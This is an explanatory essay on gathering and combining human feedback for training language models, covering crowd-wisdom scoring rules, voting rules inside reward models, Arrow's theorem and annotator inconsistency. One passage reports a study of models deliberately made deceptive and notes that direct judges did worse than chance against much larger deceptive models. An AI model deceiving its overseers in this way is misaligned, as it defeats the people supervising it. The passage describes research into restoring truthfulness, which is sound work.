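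Even the fine-tuning runs that used the least feedback started with 3,000 expert judgements and needed 1,500 more at each update. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study took an average of 52.5 minutes per review and earned $50 for each one. At that rate, 3,000 judgements would take more than 2,600 hours and cost $150,000. Carrying out 3,000 research ideas would cost about $8.6 million.

A result of 100% means that the expert liked the answers as much as if it had graded the whole training run itself. But nobody carried out the experimental plans, so the result doesn't show that those plans were good. Ye and Benton's remedy for a shortage of experts looks promising after one or two runs per method, but it can't correct an expert who is wrong.

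### When the surprising answer is right

Sometimes the majority of a crowd outvotes the people who know the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find their answer without an answer key. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

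One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, while those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose the answers are as follows:

| Answer | Actual votes | Average prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 75% | −15 points |
| No | 40% | 25% | +15 points |

The majority says yes, but the rule picks no, which is correct. To see why, imagine that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes when it isn't. Everyone knows these two figures but not which one applies, so their predictions fall somewhere between. If yes voters think it two-thirds likely that Philadelphia is the capital, they predict $\frac{2}{3}\times 90 + \frac{1}{3}\times 60 = 80\%$. If no voters think it one-quarter likely, they predict 67.5%. The average prediction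 is

$$0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 67.5\% = 75\%.$$

Predictions between 60% and 90% are too high when the true figure is 60% and too low when it is 90%, so the rule picks the right answer in both cases. Weighting votes by confidence would fail in the 60% case, because the yes votes would total $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.40$ and the no votes $0.4 \times 3/4 = 0.30$.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with known answers, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of biopsied skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people's predictions were usually close to an even split.

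The rule is guaranteed to select the best answer on the available evidence only if the people are very numerous and reason ideally. Someone must also have the relevant evidence. If every annotator believes a false claim in a well-written answer, there is no informed minority for the rule to identify.

### Rewarding honest answers

People may also have a reason to lie, either in their answers or in their predictions. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, is a scoring method meant to remove that reason. It rewards accurate predictions, and it gives each answer the score

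$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}.$$

In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores about 0.50 and "yes" about −0.22. People don't know these scores when they answer, but they can treat their own opinion as slight evidence of what others think. They therefore have reason to expect their opinion to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. Under the method's assumptions, people who believe that others are answering honestly and predicting well maximise their expected score by being honest too.

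A related method, peer prediction, can reward AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward a model if its answer helps a separate language model, which they call the expert, predict what other models will say. For a source's answer $A_s$ and another model's answer $A_t$, the reward is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

If seeing the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the other answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$. The idea is that a model that knows more can help predict the mistakes of one that knows less, but not the other way round.

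Qiu and colleagues tested this on models that earlier training had made deceptive. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on these rewards recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. But a model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

The basic theorem assumes that all the models share the same starting beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption if the pool of models and experts is large and representative. Both theorems are about reporting beliefs honestly. If every model sincerely believes the same falsehood, repeating it will still help predict the others' answers.

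### What these methods can mean for taste

Suppose the numbers from the Philadelphia example came from a question about condolence letters: 60% of people preferred the plainer letter, and on average people expected 75% to prefer it. The surprisingly popular rule would pick the warmer letter. But the people who preferred the warmer letter didn't know anything the others had missed. The result means only that warmth is more popular than people thought. A developer who labelled the warmer letter "correct" would be overruling the majority for no reason.

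Prelec and colleagues asked both kinds of question in their art study. People gave each work a thumbs up or down and guessed its market price. The paper applies the rule only to the prices, which have known answers.

The Bayesian truth serum can be useful for questions of taste because it is meant to encourage people to say what they really think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) presents it as a method for private matters such as opinions and tastes. It could discourage annotators from giving the answer they think a developer wants. The score wouldn't show whether an annotator has good taste, and an honest annotator could still score low.

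### When approval is all there is

It is a mistake to call these judgements preferences, because they can turn out to be wrong. If reviewers' opinions had been the standard for a good research idea, the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study would have been better because reviewers scored them higher, and there would have been little reason to try them out. Someone who chose a 4% inflation forecast should admit to having been wrong if inflation turns out to be 2%, but a preference for a warmer letter can't be tested against a later figure.

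A developer should choose annotators for forecasts and research ideas based on their knowledge and track record, save their comparisons, and correct the labels when results arrive.

The practical objection is that a developer has to train on something now. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that judging is usually easier than making. For example, choosing a smartphone is much easier than building one. This example is weak support because it concerns which phone a buyer would prefer, and a preference is much easier to know than whether a safety argument is sound. Still, approval is often evidence of correctness, and getting it takes far less work than a full test. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) uses this approach to improve research proposals before anyone carries them out, but does not claim that the finished research would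 necessarily be better.

That is a good reason to use approval as an estimate. In the invented example with the flawed arguments, the first round of training on approval helped, but later rounds undid the gain. A developer who treats approval as an estimate has reason to limit that training and to run some full tests. If approval were the standard, no test could show that it was wrong.

The practical view is strongest for a case like the strategy memo that nobody followed, because there will never be a result to correct the label with. The developer may have nothing better than the opinion of well-informed people. Even then, the developer should ask them which memo would have worked, because if they are asked which one they like, they may reward the better writer.

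## Combining preferences when no answer is correct

If three of five people prefer the warmer of two condolence letters, the two who prefer the plainer one haven't made a mistake, and more votes wouldn't reveal a correct letter. The developer still has to choose a voting rule to turn the votes into scores for training, and two reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

### Why annotators disagree

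Most public comparison datasets don't show disagreement between annotators, because they have one annotator per pair or keep only a combined label. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They looked for pairs where annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded why annotators disagreed, allowing more than one cause per pair.

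| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

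Only the last row is clearly about mistakes, many of which a developer can check. Much of the rest depends on what a reader likes or needs. In one pair, the user had written "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). In one answer, the model described itself as a robust server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are fair readings of the request. The percentages are rough because the researchers had to infer the annotators' reasons and agreed only moderately on them (kappa was just under 0.6 for both datasets).

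How the question is asked also affects which items people disagree about. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students judged 720 pairs of answers twice, once by rating each answer separately and once by choosing between them. Overall agreement was similar, but the items that sharply divided the students in each format overlapped by only about 25%. A 60–40 split therefore depends partly on how the question was asked, as well as on the people and the answers.

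### The voting rule inside a reward model

The Borda score of an answer is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly drawn alternative and a randomly drawn person. If $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, the score is

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by this score. The proof supposes that the developer knows $P$ for every pair and that the model can give each answer whatever score fits best. For a single prompt, training then minimises

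$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one answer's score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the slope with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = B(y).$$

The left-hand side is the share of comparisons that the model predicts $y$ will win. It equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. The function $f$ is the same for every answer and strictly increasing in $t$. An answer therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward, which completes the proof.

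*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the result to 2009 work on voting, which Siththaranjan and colleagues brought into the study of RLHF in 2024. Developers who didn't know of Borda's rule had been using it, or something close to it.

A real reward model only approximates the Borda rule, because it has to score every answer with one set of parameters. If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the Borda rule always ranks the preferred answer higher. Halpern and colleagues describe how a reward model can fail even this mild requirement. Ge and colleagues proved that a model that adds up fixed features of an answer can rank the two the wrong way round. This can happen when the parameters that best fit the other comparisons get this pair wrong, and correcting it would worsen the fit to the others by more than it improves the fit to this pair.

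### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how the Borda rule handles disagreement, using an example in which five people rank three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
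| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to both of its rivals. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes puts red 0.31 above blue, and green 1.24 below blue. The fitted formula matches red's overall record of 7 wins in 10, but it predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. Training can magnify this error. If the starting model gives each colour equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal solution gives red about 95% of the time.

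Without green, blue would have led red by 0.41. Adding green reversed the order without changing anyone's mind about red and blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a plain failure to respect the majority.

Red has an advantage, though, because nobody ranks it last, whereas two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those backed by a narrow majority. Critics usually complain that this rewards blandness, which a developer might want in a condolence letter but not in a poem. Rankings also contain little information about how strongly people feel, so the two who put blue last may hardly mind it.

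Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. Blue then beats red and green, red beats green, and blue comes first. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win. It ignores the margins, so a vote of three to two produces the same label as a vote of five to none.

When only one annotator labels each pair, as in most of the InstructGPT data, that person's choice is automatically the majority choice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that standard training satisfies majority rule under that condition. But each comparison is then decided by one person's taste, which is not what most people mean by majority rule.

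Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on MultiPref's combined labels. It gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.80 when annotators had disagreed and 0.79 when they had agreed. Training on every individual label instead lowered these figures to 0.66 and 0.67. The second model's probabilities were lower overall, but they still barely differed between pairs that divided annotators and pairs that didn't.

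### Near-duplicate answers

RLHF differs from an election, where the candidates are fixed before anyone votes, because a language model generates the candidates and often produces several versions of one answer. Under the Borda rule, the number of versions can determine which answer wins.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a warm condolence letter to a plain one. For a third, ornate letter, 65% prefer the warm letter to it and 80% prefer the plain letter to it. The warm letter wins an average of 62.5% of its comparisons and the plain letter 60%, so the warm letter comes first. If the model then generates a second ornate letter, almost identical to the first, the plain letter's average rises to 66.7% and the warm letter's only to 63.3%, so adding the near-duplicate puts the plain letter first.

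Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call such options clones in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Under one strict definition they give, green is a clone of red in the colour example because everyone ranks the two on the same side of blue. If green were just the red answer with a typo, all five people would prefer red to green, and those five wins would put red ahead of blue.

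Other rules have the opposite problem. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing where to eat, with 52% for a Chinese restaurant and 48% for an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly, 26% for each. If the option with the most first choices wins, everyone goes to the Indian restaurant.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that Procaccia and colleagues propose. It weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two almost identical ornate letters would share the weight of one, and the warm letter would come first again. The fix relies on people judging similar answers similarly, and it needs a measure of similarity. Someone has to decide whether two letters that differ only in a mention of God are near-duplicates, and many mourners would say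 they aren't.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is natural to look for a rule with none of these faults. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a certain kind of ideal rule doesn't exist. When there are at least three options, he asked for a way of turning individual rankings into a group ranking that meets four conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
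- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.

The only rules that meet all four copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's. Borda fails the third condition, as green showed. Majority votes on each pair fail the second, because they can go round in a circle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

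| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Among three answers, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Borda puts C first. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then wins by beating B. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A's win over B, and puts B first. The three rules choose different winners from the same rankings, even though nobody has miscounted.

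No reward model can represent such a cycle. Dong and colleagues consider three answers, each of which beats the next two-thirds of the time. To match those votes, each answer's score would have to be $\ln 2$ above the next one's, so the differences around the cycle would add up to $3\ln 2 \approx 2.08$. But they have to add up to zero, because the cycle ends at the same score it started from.

A reward model that makes finer distinctions between answers may expose more preference cycles. A cruder model gives the same score to answers it can't distinguish, which loses information but also hides some conflicts. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

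Arrow's theorem still leaves a developer with workable ways to combine preferences. It doesn't apply when there are only two options, where a majority vote works well. When there are more, it doesn't show that all rules are equally bad. A developer can give up one of its conditions, and Conitzer and colleagues say the general lesson is to relax the third condition. The theorem also concerns rankings, so it doesn't cover rules that use information about how strongly people feel. Nor does it cover rules that pick an answer partly by chance.

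### Other rules and the values behind them

The five people and three colours are enough to show how far the alternatives differ. (The row on the worst-off treats a lower place in someone's ranking as a worse result for that person.)

| Method | Result | What it values |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Red | Broad acceptability |
| Majority labels first | Blue | The larger side in each pair, however small its lead |
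| Keeping the spread | 60% for blue over red, with no winner declared | An accurate picture of disagreement |
| Protecting the worst-off | Red | Sparing people their worst outcome |
| Maximal lottery | Blue every time | Majority rule, with chance used to settle cycles |
| A random person's favourite | Blue 60% of the time, red 40% | Influence in proportion to numbers |
| Separate models | Blue for three people, red for two | Each person's own choice |

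Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating a divisive answer. Given one divisive pair of answers and one non-divisive pair from the MultiPref dataset, their model identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on combined labels did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The new model predicted preferences just as well as the ordinary one. An accuracy of 62% is still modest, and knowing that an answer is divisive doesn't tell developers whether the model should give it. But developers can remove divisive pairs from training or handle them separately, for example by teaching the model to ask what the user meant.

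**Protecting the worst-off.** Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal. The first answer ranks higher under a rule that compares the lowest scores, and also under one that multiplies people's scores, since $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$. A developer who thinks a serious insult to a few readers outweighs a small pleasure for many will want this kind of rule.

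Ordinary comparison data can't show how strongly people hold their preferences. If each person makes one comparison, a 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares or that two groups care intensely in opposite directions. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart. Developers would need to change their data collection only slightly, but they would have to record who made each comparison. They would also have to accept that the strength of one person's preference is roughly comparable to that of another's.

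**Optimising against pairwise preferences.** A developer can skip the single score and train a model to predict which of any two answers people would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that beat those of any rival. This is Nash learning from human feedback, and its ideal solution, if nothing holds the model near its starting point, is a maximal lottery: a set of probabilities that no other choice of answers would beat on average. (Direct preference optimisation, a popular method with a similar name, still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula and has the same trouble with cycles.)

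When one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it. In a cycle, it picks at random from several answers. For the 23 voters, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 27%, B 64% and C 9%. C, Borda's winner, is now the least likely answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour this rule, citing a proof that it is the only one that meets the main conditions of Arrow's theorem once they are restated for probabilities.

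Halpern and colleagues measure how badly a rule can do in the worst case by dividing the highest average satisfaction that any choice of answers could give by the average the rule achieves. When people's choices closely follow how strongly they feel, this ratio can be at least twice as bad for Borda as for the maximal lottery, and no rule that uses one comparison per person can improve on the lottery. That is a good reason to take the lottery seriously, although we can infer little about typical prompts from a worst case. The lottery also offers a minority nothing, because if 51% of people prefer one answer to all others, everyone gets that answer every time.

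A **lottery in proportion to support** picks a random person's favourite answer, which gives a minority its share of the outcomes. Halpern and colleagues point out that, over repeated use, sampling from several models keeps some of the variety that ordinary training removes. Random choice suits story openings, but it would be a strange way to decide whether to help someone read a partner's messages, because the same request could be granted one day and refused the next. Where there is room, the model can list several answers, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, and let the reader choose.

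### Separate models for separate users

If two people want different colours, the simplest solution is to give each the one they want. But training a separate reward model for every user would take far more comparisons than most users will ever make. Some methods therefore learn a few common patterns of taste from everyone, then estimate each user's mix of those patterns from a handful of their choices.

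It is hard to tell how well this works. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to users' questions. In each pair, one answer satisfied a list of things the user wanted, and the other deliberately left them out. Human raters scored both kinds well for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but scored the second kind somewhat lower. The best reward model chose the answer that fit the user 75.94% of the time in its best subject area, where guessing would give 50%. Models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%.

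This result suggests that general quality is a poor substitute for a user's own wishes. It is weaker evidence that personalisation is out of reach. Ma and colleagues present it as a sign that reward models struggle with personal preferences, but in the main test they didn't give general reward models any information about the user, because most aren't built to use it. Without that information, a model could hardly be expected to identify what a particular user wanted.

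Personalisation also has drawbacks that no benchmark of this kind would show. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Conitzer and colleagues note that some bodies, such as a national government, may need one system for everybody, and that separate systems with different goals could conflict. Tone is a good candidate for personalisation because a user's preference for blunt letters affects, at most, the people who receive them.

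### When several answers are acceptable

All the methods so far begin with people choosing between answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked instead whether each answer was acceptable. They recruited 20 people in Malaysia, chosen to include Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous participants. They used Malaysian online discussions to develop 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants each marked three AI-written answers as acceptable or not, and could accept all or none.

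On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. On these prompts, a rule that keeps only the top answer would discard another that also had majority support. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgements.

The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers and the low threshold of majority acceptance. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. When all three participants had to accept an answer, 21% of prompts had more than one accepted answer, against about 18% expected by chance. Chua and colleagues chose participants for variety and say that the study can't estimate what Malaysians in general think.

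The study has stronger evidence about the effect of the question than about the effect of the country. When annotators have to pick a winner, they pick one for every pair, even if they would have been happy with both answers. If they are asked whether each answer is acceptable, they can say that both are.

Chua and colleagues illustrate their argument with the year of Malaysia's independence. A single-winner rule would reward "1957", when the Federation of Malaya became independent. But Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, so an annotator who thinks of the country in its present form could reasonably choose 1963.

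"When did the Federation of Malaya become independent?" and "When was Malaysia formed?" each have one answer that anyone can look up. Annotators who give different years may agree about both events and disagree only about which question the user meant, so I don't think their disagreement shows that facts depend on who you ask. A vote might show which reading is more common, but it can't settle when either event happened. The best response probably gives both dates and says what happened on each. When annotators split over an apparent fact, a developer should therefore check whether the prompt is ambiguous before blaming the annotators or counting their votes.

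### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to searching for a better voting rule at all, because they think the search assumes that an AI system should aim for what people prefer.

The best-known argument for that assumption is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that people agree about how likely different outcomes are. Suppose also that the system always prefers any option that everyone prefers. Then the system's goal must be a weighted sum of people's individual goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the axioms, arguing that people often can't compare options and that this isn't irrational. The theorem also leaves open how to compare one person's gains with another's, which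 is a moral question.

Their more practical argument is that a vote may measure the wrong thing. If most users said they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, that would be good evidence about enjoyment, but it would be odd to conclude that the model should write them, because nobody asked the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a demeaning remark about a minority, counting all votes equally will train a model to make such remarks. Giving more weight to the people affected may be fairer, and also more accurate because they tend to know more about the harm.

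One alternative to combining preferences is for the people affected by a system to negotiate standards for its role, as people do with rules of the road. A good assistant would respect its user's wishes within those standards. On this view, annotators' choices are evidence about whether an answer meets a standard. That fits how developers often use those choices, since annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless and seldom report what they want for themselves.

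People disagree about standards too. Halpern and colleagues make this point about the written principles in Constitutional AI, which are themselves the product of combining people's views. Someone must still decide what to do when two principles conflict. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters, each with its own ranking of the answers, but someone would still have to choose a voting rule to combine those rankings.

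Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several answers to the worry about disagreement. Developers could use standards that people would agree to if they bargained, even if no bargaining takes place. People who disagree can use different systems, as long as those systems hardly affect outsiders. Agreeing on a few rules should be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences about everything.

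The last two answers are persuasive. The first gives a lot of power to whoever works out what people would have agreed to, probably the developer, whereas a panel with real authority would at least have to vote.

The objection is strongest where an answer affects someone who isn't choosing it, such as the writer whose story the model copies. It is much weaker for the condolence letter, because the developer mainly wants to know what readers like, and negotiating a standard of gentleness would be a slower way to find that out.

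## Testing whether a stated preference is stable

Every rule for combining preferences assumes that annotators have preferences to combine. Suppose someone picks the warmer of two condolence letters on Monday and the plainer one on Thursday, without learning anything new in between. No public test can show that either choice was wrong. But a developer who trains on Monday's choice treats it as the person's taste, and Thursday's choice is a reason to doubt that it is.

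A developer can test for stability in four ways:

- Ask the same question again later.
- Reword the question without changing its meaning.
- Show the two answers in the opposite order.
- Compare the person's judgements of related items, such as several letters that differ in warmth.

An annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer will look stable if asked the same question again, but not if the two answers are swapped. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will look stable in both cases.

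In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

If people give the same answer both times on 68% of pairs, there is more than one possible explanation. Everyone might have a mild preference and pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Or people might have a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, since $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. Asking a third time wouldn't separate these explanations, because both predict three matching answers 52% of the time. Asking a fourth time would start to separate them, because mild preferences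 would produce a two–two split on 15% of pairs and the mixture would produce one on 24%.

People are more consistent on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

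In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They start from two older ideas in the study of opinion and choice.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report. Later researchers suggested that these people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

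The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations stand out at the time. For example, people may choose one option over another but rate the other higher when they score each separately. They also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds:

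| Response | What produces it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the item or misunderstands the scale | Fix the task or screen annotators |
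| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Train on it, allowing for differences between people |

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can look identical in the data, so Ghafouri and colleagues separate them by the content of the item. They call an unstable response a non-attitude if the item gives nobody a plausible reason to prefer one score to another, and a constructed preference if there are several reasonable ways to judge the item.

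### Two datasets and a 15-point threshold

They looked for unstable responses in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Participants saw up to four answers to their opening prompt and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

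Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They treated two prompts as a matched pair if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two prompts differed by 15 points or more.

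The paper's main text reports that more than 5% of annotators in each dataset showed large inconsistencies. Its appendix gives much higher rates for matched pairs, 55% of 43,933 in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. These higher rates are poor measures of instability. The PRISM figure probably includes many cases where someone gave different scores to different answers to one prompt, which is what the task asked for. In PluriHarms, four of the seven matched pairs of prompts differed in ways that should have changed the score.

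### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

A stricter analysis of PRISM began with 136 inconsistent pairs. Only 65 had both matching prompts and identical answers, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. In those 44 cases, the same person's scores for the same text differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read and classified each case.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
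|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting and an offer of help in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

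Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting are hard to reconcile with a settled taste, but they don't prove that the person's ranking would have been unstable. Participants scored opening answers beside others, so the same greeting might look excellent next to three bad answers and ordinary next to three good ones. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that the slider adds some noise within each person's ratings.

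The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to these 44 cases, which were all chosen because they were inconsistent, so it can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues find it telling that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 about opinions, values or creative tasks were. Much of that pattern follows from their definition, because they classified cases as non-attitudes partly by whether the content could support a preference.

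The other eight cases involved factual questions. One person rated an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for other people to find) 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, but a developer would learn more by checking the explanation against the rules of geocaching than by collecting a third rating.

### Rewording a request

The rewording test used the seven pairs of prompts from PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent, but the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 responses to these pairs. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but in 7.9% of 392 responses it scored more than 15 points lower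 than the other. One annotator scored a description of children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6.

Seven pairs are very few, and one researcher decided which were equivalent and which prompt was worse. The results also varied a lot between pairs, with 5% of responses inconsistent for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for the reactor requests. Because no one in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, the test can't separate the effect of new wording from changes that would have happened with the same wording.

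Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, two of whom changed their scores by at least 15 points after a rewording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found less sensitivity to wording. Its ten annotators worked from paraphrased instructions and still agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.80.

### Dropping the inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis used a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

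$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the annotator's scores}}.$$

The researchers treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50.

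This measure doesn't test whether people give the same score when asked again. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at 11 levels of harm, so a theme can contain both harmless and dangerous requests. An annotator who gives 90 to everything about children and 10 to everything about office software would have a ratio of 0. Another who reads each request and scores the harmless ones low and the dangerous ones high in both themes would have a ratio of about 1, despite doing the job better. Careful readers may also give lower scores on average because they notice when an alarming topic comes with an innocent request.

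The 18.6% figure is also hard to match with the detailed results. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure seems to add the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Many of the prompts were borderline by design, which makes verdicts easier to flip. A fair test would also show how many verdicts flip when a random half of the annotators is dropped.

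### What a stable answer proves

Repeat tests don't show whether annotators interpret a question the same way. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could pass every repeat test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise this limit and recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria.

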